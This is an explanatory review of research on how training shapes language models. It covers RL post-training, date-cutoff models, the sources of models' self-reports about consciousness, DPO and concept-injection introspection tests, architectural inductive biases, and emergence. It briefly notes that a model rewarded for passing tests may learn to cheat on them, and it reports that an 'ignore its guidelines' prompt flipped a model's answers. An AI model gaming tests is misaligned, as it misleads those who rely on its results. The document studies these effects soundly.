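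Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, could inspect every step a model took. They pretrained a small transformer on a puzzle in which fixed rules replace strings of letters with single letters. If the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The pretraining text contained only single steps. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to one letter and was rewarded only for the right final answer. The researchers made the harder puzzles too long to finish one step at a time within the output limit.

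At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 test puzzles in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved puzzles at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", and reused them across puzzles. These shortcuts are better evidence that reinforcement learning produced something new than a pass@*k* score alone, because the pretraining text is known not to have taught them as steps. They still depended on pretraining, however. A model pretrained on a similar proportion of reducing steps, but with fewer of them in a row, did not develop the shortcuts to the same degree.

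They found a similar result in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on a task of simplifying logical circuits. Before reinforcement learning, the model rarely solved any circuits at the four levels that required shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at those levels within 16 attempts.

*KARL* (2026) claims a similar result for an agent that searches for information. After training, its best score in two attempts exceeded its base model's best in 16. This is much weaker evidence, because a base model that can solve a problem 1% of the time will still fail all 16 attempts in 85% of cases.

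Qu (2026) points out in *Primitives and Paths* that no number of failures can prove that a model lacks an ability, and argues that whether reinforcement learning teaches or elicits an ability depends on the base model. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it knows the separate steps but almost never combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it to combine them, provided that it succeeds often enough to earn a reward. If it lacks some of the steps, it needs other training first. In Qu's tests, small models that could reliably perform every step failed to improve when they never produced a whole solution. A modest amount of supervised practice on whole solutions was enough to make reinforcement learning work.

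This account fits the evidence well. It would mean that LittleLearner failed because it lacked the skills that grade 8 problems require, and that the letter puzzles were a success because the base model knew every rule. It also suggests that the difference between elicitation and acquisition is partly a matter of degree. A solution that turns up once in 100,000 attempts is in a sense present in the base model, but it isn't useful until training makes it common.

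### Models with a cutoff date

Another way to limit what a model knows is to train it only on text from before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists similar projects, including Ranke-4B, a series of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Telling a modern model to act as if it were 1930 does not reliably remove its later knowledge, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

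If Talkie can do something that depends on a discovery made after its cutoff, it must have worked out how from older text, unless newer text got into its training data. Such leaks are hard to rule out. Constantin (2026), in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, built a small model with a cutoff of 1900 for about $80. He left out every document he couldn't date and still could not guarantee that no text from after 1900 remained.

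Post-training can also introduce modern influence. According to its model card, *talkie-1930-13b-it*, the chat version of Talkie, first learned from etiquette manuals, encyclopedias and other reference works published before 1931. It then went through preference optimisation with a language model as the judge. The judge was probably a modern model, so some of the chat version's manner may come from the 2020s. The base model is therefore safer to use for studying where behaviour comes from.

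Limiting training data by date also excludes different material than limiting it to a school curriculum. Talkie's training data may include advanced physics from the 1920s, but it contains nothing about chatbots.

### Where a model's statements about itself come from

When asked whether they are conscious, many assistants answer that "as an AI language model" they have no feelings. They could have learned this from post-training or from pretraining on web text, which has included many chatbot transcripts since 2023. Šekrst traced the phrase through the training data and checkpoints of two model families, Pythia and Olmo 2. Pythia's pretraining text, the Pile, dates from 2020, before such transcripts were common, while Olmo 2's includes them. Šekrst tested 34 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, 32 of an Olmo 2 model with 1 billion, and three post-training stages of the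 same Olmo 2 model.

The table shows how often three phrases occur per billion tokens. Dolma is a close but inexact stand-in for Olmo 2's pretraining text.

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Olmo 2 fine-tuning data | Olmo 2 preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI language model" | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

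The first phrase appears roughly 700 times in Dolma's 2.6 trillion tokens and 1,700 times in the 0.65 billion tokens of fine-tuning data.

Šekrst expected the Olmo base model to have learned from the web to continue "As an AI language model, I don't have" with "feelings", but it had not. At the end of pretraining, the model gave "feelings" a probability of 0.0013 as the next word, and gave "access", a common continuation of "I don't have", a probability of 0.96. After supervised fine-tuning, the probability of "feelings" was 0.25. The base model could write about machines that talk about themselves, but it did not speak as an AI by default, and 74% of the passages in which it did so came from prompts that asked for a story about a chatbot.

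Šekrst also asked about consciousness and other aspects of inner life, in several ways.

| Share of Olmo 2 outputs that… | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | Final assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| speak as an AI, all prompts | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| claim an inner life, asked plainly | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| deny it, asked plainly | 41.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% |
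| deny it, after a prompt that says the model has none | 53.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

Šekrst concludes that supervised fine-tuning "put the I in AI" and that preference optimisation then suppressed many of the remaining claims to an inner life. The figures support this for the model's voice and wording. However, the base model already denied an inner life 41% of the time when asked plainly, though seldom as an AI, and fine-tuning barely changed the rate of denial.

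The tracing locates the change well, because each stage continued training the same model. But it doesn't show which part of fine-tuning produced the phrase, because fine-tuning introduced the conversation format, the chat template and thousands of scripted denials at once. Repeating the fine-tuning of the 1-billion-parameter model without the denials would separate their effect from that of the format and template, and would take little compute.

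### Why neither answer is good evidence

For a statement to be evidence of a state, the statement has to be more likely when the state is present than when it is absent. The strength of a denial as evidence against consciousness is the ratio

*P*(denial | not conscious) / *P*(denial | conscious)

If the ratio is 1, the denial is not evidence either way about whether the model has experiences. In preference optimisation, the person or program that picks the better response has no access to the model's internal states. So even if the model did have experiences, the example conversations and preferences would have been the same, and the model would presumably have learned the same denial. Šekrst compares such a statement to a recording of someone saying that it is raining, which is not evidence about today's weather.

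The same reasoning applies to a model that says it is conscious. Pretraining text is full of people describing their feelings, and a developer could also train an assistant to claim feelings. When a chatbot says it is afraid of being switched off, this is therefore no better evidence about whether it has an inner life than when it denies having one. An assistant trained to say that the matter is uncertain gives no better evidence either. This argument does not affect doubts about machine consciousness that rest on other grounds.

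The final Olmo assistant's answers change with the prompt in ways that suggest a learned response to certain kinds of question. When asked directly whether it was conscious, it answered no in 23 of 25 cases. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes in 19 of 25. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 cases, with details such as walks by the river and morning birdsong. Without the chat template, 32.4% of its answers to plain questions included claims of an inner life, about the same rate as the base model.

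One objection is that people also learn from others how to talk about their feelings, and nobody dismisses their reports for that reason. Šekrst replies that there is independent evidence that human reports depend on human states. For example, reports of sensation vary with the strength of the stimulus. No comparable evidence exists for these models' statements about consciousness, though Šekrst does not treat this as proof that no internal state contributes to what the models say. The data come from small models, and a larger assistant might give more consistent answers. But consistency alone would be weak evidence that the answers depend on internal states, because training can produce it too.

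Researchers could get better evidence by identifying an internal state without relying on the model's reports, changing that state while keeping the prompt the same, and checking whether the model's report changes to match. They have begun to do this by injecting concepts into a model's activations, though a model that can sometimes name an injected concept may still not experience anything.

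## What do the training objective and the architecture contribute?

One of the clearest comparisons of training objectives uses the concept-injection task, in which a model has to report a change that researchers make to its activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) trained copies of one model on the same answers with different objectives. Some copies became better at noticing an injected concept and others did not, even though the answers came from an ordinary preference dataset covering subjects such as maths, code and science.

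### Two ways to learn from the same answers

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a prompt *x* and an example answer *y*. Its loss is

−ln π(*y* | *x*)

where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model assigns to the whole answer. This is the loss from pretraining, added up over the tokens of the answer. Training lowers it by making everything about the answer more probable, including its facts, wording and layout.

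Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs two answers to each prompt, a preferred one *y*₊ and a rejected one *y*₋. It also uses a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, whose probabilities are π₀. Let

*r*(*y*) = ln π(*y* | *x*) − ln π₀(*y* | *x*)

be the amount by which training has changed the log-probability of an answer. The DPO loss is then

−ln σ(*β*[*r*(*y*₊) − *r*(*y*₋)]), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

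At the start, both values of *r* are zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Suppose *β* is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 15. The difference is 20, σ(0.1 × 20) is about 0.88, and the loss falls to about 0.13. The loss would fall just as far if training lowered both log-probabilities, the preferred answer's by 5 and the rejected answer's by 25. DPO only requires the model to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model did. Whatever the two answers share, such as their language or topic, largely cancels out.

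### Noticing an injected concept

Lindsey (2026) introduced the injection task at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To inject "bread", researchers take the difference between a model's activations on a prompt about bread and its average activations on prompts about other words, then add it to the model's activations, much as they add a persona vector. They tell the model that a researcher may inject "thoughts", and ask whether it detects one and what it is about. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time when the layer and strength were right.

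*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses the same task with open models. Its main score is how often the model reports an injected thought when there is one (the true-positive rate) minus how often it reports one when there is none (the false-positive rate). A model that answers at random or always says no scores zero.

The researchers first tested the published checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned model both reported injected thoughts constantly, whether or not there were any. The DPO checkpoint was the first with almost no false positives and a moderate rate of true positives. But Olmo's DPO stage also used different data from its supervised stage, so comparing the checkpoints can't show whether the objective or the data caused the change.

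To separate them, the researchers started from the supervised checkpoint and trained it with LoRA on 5,000 preference pairs, changing the objective or the labels each time:

| Training | Score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | −11.5 ± 2.4 |
| DPO | +14.4 ± 1.6 |
| DPO without the reference model | +12.8 ± 2.1 |
| A different contrastive loss, with a penalty for drifting from the start | +14.3 ± 1.6 |
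| DPO with preferences shuffled | +0.6 ± 2.8 |
| DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 ± 3.2 |
| Supervised, on preferred answers | −13.5 ± 3.6 |
| Supervised, on preferred answers, with the drift penalty | −15.6 ± 3.6 |
| Supervised, on rejected answers | −16.2 ± 3.6 |

Supervised training on the preferred answers barely changed the score. Training on the rejected answers instead gave nearly the same result, which suggests that the quality of the answers hardly matters under this objective.

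For the shuffled version, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs. The model trained on the same text with the same loss formula, but the preferences were no longer consistent. Its score was near zero, so the text and the formula alone aren't enough to produce the effect. Reversing every pair lowered the score well below the starting point, which is further evidence that the direction of the preferences matters.

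The remaining versions rule out narrower explanations. Removing the reference model, which keeps training from changing the model too much, made little difference to DPO, and adding a similar restraint to supervised training didn't help, so this restraint doesn't explain why DPO worked. Another contrastive loss also worked, which shows that the effect doesn't depend on the exact DPO formula. The supervised stage isn't necessary either, because DPO applied directly to the base model gave a score of +8.4.

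No single kind of data seems to be responsible for the positive scores. When the researchers left out one of the eight kinds at a time, scores stayed between +8.3 and +14.2. Training on one kind alone gave scores from +3.8 for safety data to +14.9 for multilingual data.

### Better detection or a different default answer?

This is good evidence that contrast between better and worse answers matters, but the score mixes a model's sensitivity to the injection with its general readiness to say yes. Suppose a model notices nothing and would report an injected thought in 60% of trials, with or without an injection. A strong injection also garbles some answers, and the judge counts garbled answers as "no". If the injection garbles a fifth of the answers, the model reports a thought in 48% of the trials with an injection, against 60% of the trials without one, and its score is −12. If it learned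 to say no by default, its score would rise to zero even though it still noticed nothing. Some of the improvement over the starting checkpoint may therefore have nothing to do with noticing injections.

To score clearly above zero, however, the model has to answer "yes" more often when there is an injection than when there isn't, and a default of "no" can't produce that difference. The cleanest comparison is therefore between ordinary DPO (+14.4) and shuffled DPO (+0.6).

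Contrastive training mainly made the yes-or-no answer more reliable. The models differed much less in naming the concept. The model trained with ordinary DPO both detected and named it in 7.0% of injection trials, compared with 4.6% after supervised training on the preferred answers and 3.6% after shuffled DPO.

The result also depends on *β*. The DPO score was +14.4 at 0.1, but +5.8 at 0.01 and −0.3 at 0.5. On the base version of Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, the best of three settings gave only +4.6, while Google's post-trained version scored +38.2. The researchers appear to have trained each version only once, so the margins may not include the variation between seeds. Overall, contrastive training can produce this behaviour but does not always do so.

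It is harder to tell whether DPO teaches the model to detect injections or brings out an ability it already had. The researchers traced part of the mechanism in Gemma 3. An injected concept activates many features in the layers just after the injection. These features suppress "gate" features in later layers, which otherwise push the answer towards "no". Resetting the strongest gates to their usual activity lowered detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The gates respond to injection much more weakly in the base model, so post-training seems to build at least part of the mechanism.

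Other results suggest that models detect more than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into a model's activations for an earlier part of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking whether one had occurred. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model they tested almost always answered no, but its middle layers contained a clear signal of the injection. Adding a document about how models might introspect raised the probability of "yes" after an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while the false-positive rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A similar document, however, made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model less accurate.

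Training models to refuse or deny things may hide some of this ability. In Gemma 3, removing a direction in the activations associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives from 0 to 7.3%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also tested DPO on about 1,000 pairs in which the preferred answer affirmed that the model has something like internal states and the rejected one denied it. At moderate injection strength, this improved the score in all five models tested. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not, and it often led models to report injected thoughts indiscriminately, so the effect of the data depended on the training objective.

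### What noticing an injection shows

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspection. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate, must depend causally on that state, and must not rely on reading the model's earlier output. The description must also come from an internal representation of the state. Having a thought about bread, for example, is different from noticing that one is having it. Lindsey says the experiments give only indirect evidence for the last criterion.

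In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that a model could pass the injection test by detecting that something is unusual, without representing its own states. They added trials with no injection in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had done well on the original test, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When given a choice between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither, the models could not reliably tell the first two apart. The researchers conclude that there is not enough evidence to show that models introspect, which leaves open whether they do.

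*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detecting a change in one's own activations is introspection, provided that the report depends on the change through an internal route and isn't a direct translation of it into words. The dispute is partly about what "introspection" means. The objection still matters for the training experiment, because nobody knows whether DPO made Olmo sensitive to injections in particular or to anything unusual. Giving the trained versions Singh and colleagues' extra trials would settle this with little extra work. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that results in open models depend heavily on the prompt's wording, although some evidence of introspection remained after its controls.

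### Predicting behaviour from the objective

Researchers can also study an objective without training anything, by working out what a system trained on it should be good and bad at and then testing existing models. This reasoning explains why a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) applied it to next-token prediction in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. They compare the objective's influence to human back pain, which biologists attribute partly to walking upright on a body plan that evolved for four legs.

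Their main prediction was that models would do better when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should make no difference. Decoding a cipher is such a task. If every letter has moved forward 13 places in the alphabet, there is exactly one right answer. But a model that decodes imperfectly has to weigh the evidence from the letters against its expectations about text:

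*P*(message | cipher) ∝ *P*(cipher | message) × *P*(message)

Suppose the letters fit the true message ten times better than they fit a more ordinary sentence, but the ordinary sentence is a hundred times more probable as text. The model will then give the ordinary sentence, which is wrong, ten times the probability of the true message.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the decoded text was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. It reversed 97% of word lists correctly when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it wasn't. It also did better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones, correctly translating 42% of sentences into the usual form of Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23% into a rare variant. McCoy and colleagues found the same tendencies in four other models.

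Successful predictions support the explanation, but they don't isolate the effect of the objective. The researchers had no model trained on the same text with a different objective, and the probability of a sentence reflects the data as much as the task of predicting it. Other learners, including people, might also do better with familiar material.

Reasoning models provided a partial test, because developers also train them with reinforcement learning to reach correct answers. If the tendencies come from next-token prediction, a second objective should weaken them without removing them. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and found roughly this pattern. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The difference between common and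 rare tasks mostly disappeared but returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking o1 to put words that all began with "i" in alphabetical order.

They also counted the tokens o1 used while reasoning. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% when using the first letter of each word and 99.9% when using the second, but the unusual second-letter version took far more tokens. Token counts are useful for studying newer models, which may make too few mistakes on such tasks for accuracy to be informative.

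o1 differs from GPT-4 in more than its training objective, and OpenAI did not disclose how it trained o1. A better test would be to give the cipher task to the Olmo 3 base model and to the version trained directly from it with reinforcement learning. Comparing the two would show how much reinforcement learning reduces the sensitivity to probability.

### What an architecture makes easy to learn

Any set of examples fits many rules. The sequence 2, 4, 8 might continue with 16, if each number doubles, or with 14, if the differences are 2, 4 and 6. A learner that picks one rule without further evidence has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. In a neural network, some of this bias comes from the architecture.

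Language models have mostly used two kinds of architecture. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and summarises everything so far in a list of numbers of fixed length, its state *h*:

*h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

where *x*ₜ is the current token. The LSTM, long the most popular recurrent network, adds controls on what the state keeps and discards. A transformer instead keeps a separate record of every earlier token and uses attention to combine them:

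*o*ₜ = Σ *a*ₜᵢ*v*ᵢ, summing over all positions *i* up to *t*

Here *v*ᵢ is the information stored at position *i*, and the weight *a*ₜᵢ depends on how well that position matches a query computed at position *t*. If the sentence "Ana has the key" appears near the beginning of a text, a transformer can retrieve that information directly a thousand words later, whereas a recurrent network must have kept it in its state the whole time.

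This difference may matter for in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. Researchers noticed this ability in language models at about the time that transformers replaced recurrent networks and models began training on much more text, so either change could explain it. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) varied the data and the architecture separately.

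The training data were handwritten characters from many alphabets instead of words. Each training sequence showed eight characters, each followed by its label, and then one more character for the network to label. Every kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels. In "bursty" sequences, however, the final character had already appeared three times with its label, so the network could instead copy the label from earlier in the sequence. Language is similarly bursty, since a rare name that appears once in an article will probably appear again soon.

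To test in-context learning, Chan and colleagues used two characters that the network had never seen in training and assigned their labels at random for each sequence. The network couldn't rely on memorised labels, and guessing would be right half the time. A separate test used characters from training that had not appeared earlier in the sequence, so the network could label them only from memory.

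Transformers learned from context when the training data were bursty and included many kinds of character, each fairly rare. Raising the number of kinds from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning and weakened memorisation. So did giving each character several possible labels, which imitates words with several meanings. This makes sense, because using the context becomes relatively more useful when memorising is harder.

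At first, no network was good at both kinds of learning. Real language models are, and the researchers found a possible reason in how often different words occur. In many languages, word frequency roughly follows Zipf's law:

frequency ∝ 1 / rank^*α*, with *α* close to 1

When *α* is near 1, the second most common word is about half as frequent as the most common, and the hundredth is about a hundredth as frequent. When character frequencies followed this pattern, the transformer memorised the common characters and still learned new ones from context.

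Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters, including LSTMs, did not learn from context on the same data. Transformers also failed when the data lacked the right properties, so learning from context depended on the combination of data and architecture.

Later comparisons suggest that models can learn in context without attention. *Is attention required for ICL?* (2023) covered convolutional networks and several newer alternatives to the transformer. On one test, some architectures stayed near 0.5 throughout training, while others, not all of them transformers, scored around 0.9. Chan and colleagues' result is therefore best read as a finding about the older recurrent networks they tested.

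A fixed-size state does impose a limit on memory, whatever the training. A state that stores *b* bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ different histories. A list of *n* items, each chosen from *k* possibilities, has *k*ⁿ versions, so the network can only reproduce every list exactly if

*n* ≤ *b* / log₂ *k*

This may be why Jelassi and colleagues found in 2024 that transformers copy text better than state-space models, a newer family of networks with a fixed-size state. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) cites their result. Limited storage is a less likely explanation in Chan and colleagues' task, which involved only eight labelled characters. It seems more likely that the recurrent networks could have represented a solution but training did not lead them to it.

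### Impossible languages

Linguists use the same idea of inductive bias to explain why human languages share some features. For example, no known language forms negatives by counting the words in the sentence. Noam Chomsky and others have argued that people can't acquire "impossible" languages with rules like this in the normal way, but that language models learn them as easily as real ones. If so, the models would be uninformative about human language.

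In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues altered English text in several ways, trained small GPT-2 models on each version, and found that the more unnatural the language was, the worse the models learned it. Wang and Ma describe these experiments and attempt a simpler version in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026).

A language can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to the learner. One of Kallini and colleagues' alterations shuffled the words at random. There are 10! ways to arrange ten different words, so random shuffling can add up to ln 10!, or about 15 nats (1.5 per word), to the lowest possible loss for the sentence. A higher loss on randomly shuffled text therefore doesn't show a preference for natural language.

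The test is fairer when the alteration is reversible, meaning that each English sentence corresponds to exactly one altered sentence and vice versa. The altered sentence is then as probable in its language as the original is in English, so the lowest possible loss for the whole sentence is the same. Any difference between models trained on the two languages comes from the learners or from how the tokenizer splits the text.

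The choice of control language also matters. The linguist Tim Hunter argued in a 2025 reply that Kallini and colleagues did not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones. Constituents are the phrases that make up a sentence, and the rules of human grammars refer to them rather than to word counts. A model may do poorly with a counting rule because the rule is complicated, rather than because it involves counting. To show a bias towards human-like grammar, researchers would have to compare the model's performance on that rule with its performance on an equally complicated rule about phrases.

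Wang and Ma trained GPT-2 small and an LSTM on three versions of English. One was unaltered, one had every sentence reversed, and one placed the negation differently depending on whether the number of words was odd or even. They ran the experiment on a small set of simple generated sentences and on the BabyLM corpus. GPT-2 learned ordinary English best, and its loss on reversed English was up to 2.25 times as high. The LSTM showed little difference between the versions.

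They trained only one model for each condition, so small differences may be due to the random seed, and they rightly present the results as descriptive. It is also debatable whether reversed sentences form an impossible language in Chomsky's sense, because reversal keeps the words of each phrase together. The counting rule is a much better example, and the best one they tested, but GPT-2 learned it almost as well as ordinary English on the BabyLM corpus. It therefore gave the weakest evidence that impossible languages are hard for models to learn.

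### Common and rare languages

Recent studies have examined whether models learn common types of language more easily than rare ones, a related question that is easier to test. In *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) built 32 artificial languages from five yes-or-no choices about word order, such as whether adjectives come before or after nouns. The languages included crossing dependencies, a construction found in Swiss German. In English words, it looks like "We Hans the house helped paint", where "Hans" goes with "helped" and "the house" with "paint".

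They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers, some with an added stack, a memory from which the network can read only the most recently added item. This structure suits phrases nested inside other phrases. One version, the superposition stack, blends the results of several possible actions into one record. The other, the nondeterministic stack, tracks many possible sequences of actions and can in theory handle a wider range of grammars.

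The networks trained on short sentences. On new short sentences they all did about equally well, with an average perplexity of 33 or 34. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. Differences appeared when the tests also included longer and more complex sentences:

| Average perplexity over seven test sets | No stack | Superposition stack | Nondeterministic stack |
|---|---|---|---|
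| Simple recurrent network | 383 | 286 | 344 |
| LSTM | 344 | 482 | 554 |
| Transformer | 316 | 321 | 347 |

The superposition stack helped the simple recurrent network, hurt the LSTM and made little difference to the transformer, so the effect of a stack depends on the architecture. The simple recurrent network with this stack did best overall and tended to do better on word orders that are common among the world's languages. In the tests of crossing dependencies, the transformers tended to do worse on those word orders. El-Naggar and colleagues suggest that limited memory may guide learners towards human-like patterns, in line with the theory that children's limited memory helps them learn language.

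They also offer the less interesting explanation that some architectures train unreliably. Results sometimes varied a lot between the five seeds, especially with the more powerful stack. A few very bad results can also greatly raise average perplexity. On long sentences, the plain recurrent network's perplexity averaged 346 across the languages, with a standard deviation of 510, so its poor average is probably due in part to a few languages on which it failed badly.

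In *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) kept the architecture fixed and varied the grammar more widely. They used computer grammars to express the same meanings in 96 constructed languages, and trained GPT-2 small on each with three seeds. The languages differed partly in how they turn a clause like "John destroyed the city" into a noun phrase like "John's destruction of the city". The models' preferences matched the world's languages fairly well for basic word order and the marking of subjects and objects. They matched less well for subordinate clauses and such noun phrases, where the models also learned combinations that are rare or unknown in real languages.

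So language models do not learn every language equally well, but their biases only partly match the patterns in human languages. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld think the mismatches may arise because human languages are shaped by what people use them for, while the models are trained only to predict sentences. This leaves open whether people need innate constraints to learn their languages, since a pattern can be common because it is useful rather than because it is easy to learn.

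### Making a fair comparison

When two architectures give different results, the researcher's choices may be responsible. The most common precaution is to give the networks the same number of parameters, as Chan and colleagues did. But this can leave them unequal in other ways. Their standard transformer had 12 layers and represented each item with 64 numbers. By the end of a sequence of 17 items, its attention could draw on

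2 × 12 × 64 × 17 = 26,112

stored numbers, since each layer keeps two lists of 64 for every item. By a rough count, an LSTM with as many parameters has a state of between 500 and 2,000 numbers, depending on its depth. Matching the size of the memory instead would require a much larger LSTM. Equal numbers of parameters don't guarantee equal computation either, because attention does more work as the text gets longer.

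Which quantity to match depends on the question. A developer choosing an architecture for a product would want to know which performs best for a given amount of computation. A linguist studying what learners can infer from limited experience would hold the text constant and worry less about computation. A claim about inductive bias mainly requires that both networks can represent the solution, since otherwise the experiment measures capacity. Researchers can check this by training the weaker network directly on the target task. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, that would mean assigning labels at random in every training sequence, so that the network has to use the context. If the LSTM succeeded with this training but still failed with the bursty data, the difference between the networks would be due to bias.

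Tuning is harder to equalise because each architecture works best with its own learning rate and batch size, and a setting that suits transformers may make a recurrent network fail. El-Naggar and colleagues tried ten settings for each model and chose the one with the lowest loss on held-out short sentences. With nine architectures, 32 languages and five seeds, the main experiment required 1,440 trained networks, which was practical only because each had about 200,000 parameters. Ten settings may be enough for a simple network but too few for a complicated one, and the setting that works best on short sentences may not work best on long ones. Reporting how each architecture's best score improves with the number of settings tried would show whether more tuning might change the ranking.

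Comparisons of objectives have the same problem. The researchers who compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning used the same learning rate for both, but they tried three values of *β* for DPO and describe no similar search for supervised training. If they had tried only *β* = 0.5, they would have found no benefit from DPO. A better-tuned supervised run might have done better than −13.5. But Olmo's developers had already given the starting checkpoint a full course of supervised fine-tuning with their own settings, and that checkpoint scored −11.5, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

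## When does a behaviour appear, and how much depends on chance?

Even when researchers tune two training methods equally well, the resulting models may differ for reasons unrelated to the methods. One run may acquire an ability earlier than the other, so the comparison depends on when the researchers test them. Either run may also do unusually well or badly because of its random seed.

Studies of when abilities appear usually use the word "emergence", which has three meanings. In the first sense, a behaviour emerges if nobody taught it directly. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, write that linguistic knowledge emerges as a "side effect" of learning to predict words, and emergent misalignment is also not taught directly. In the second sense, a behaviour emerges if it appears at some point in training, perhaps gradually, so even a skill that developers teach directly,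 such as multiplication, can emerge. In the third and most disputed sense, an ability emerges if small models lack it and larger ones suddenly have it.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

The dispute began in 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues defined emergent abilities as those that large models have and smaller ones lack, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict them. Multi-digit arithmetic was a prominent example in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. If the pattern were general, a larger model might also acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

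Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score answers. Loss usually falls smoothly as models grow, so the probability *p* of getting a single token right, which is e^(−loss), rises smoothly too. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability *p*. An all-or-nothing score counts the answer only if all ten are right, which happens with probability *p*¹⁰:

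| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while a score that requires every token to be right stays near zero and then jumps. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a true score of 0.6% has a 55% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test.

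The GPT-3 models' accuracy on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition jumped with size, but when Schaeffer and colleagues counted the errors in the same answers, the improvement was smooth. Using more test questions, they found that even the small models scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests on which others had identified emergent abilities. More than 92% of those abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

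This explains how a jump can arise without a sudden change in the model, but it doesn't show that every jump arises this way. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects to the formula that the researchers used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench. For results that rise with size, it is

emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared step between neighbouring sizes)

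Suppose four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps between them are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the median squared step is 100. The emergence score is the range of the scores, 85, divided by the square root of that median, 10, which gives 8.5. This is below the threshold for a jump, even though the largest model scores 70 points more than the second largest.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used continuous scores, such as the probability of the right answer, to test checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams. Performance still improved markedly only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. All-or-nothing scores also suit some tasks, such as preparing an invoice, where one wrong digit makes the result wrong.

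### What many seeds reveal

Most of the evidence on both sides came from one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead trained small transformers from 200 seeds at each size. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size.

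Suppose successful models score 90% and the others 0%. If the share of successes rises from 40% to 60% as models get larger, the average score rises from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from 0% to 90%. A researcher who trains only one model of each size will probably see the jump and miss the gradual rise in the share of successes.

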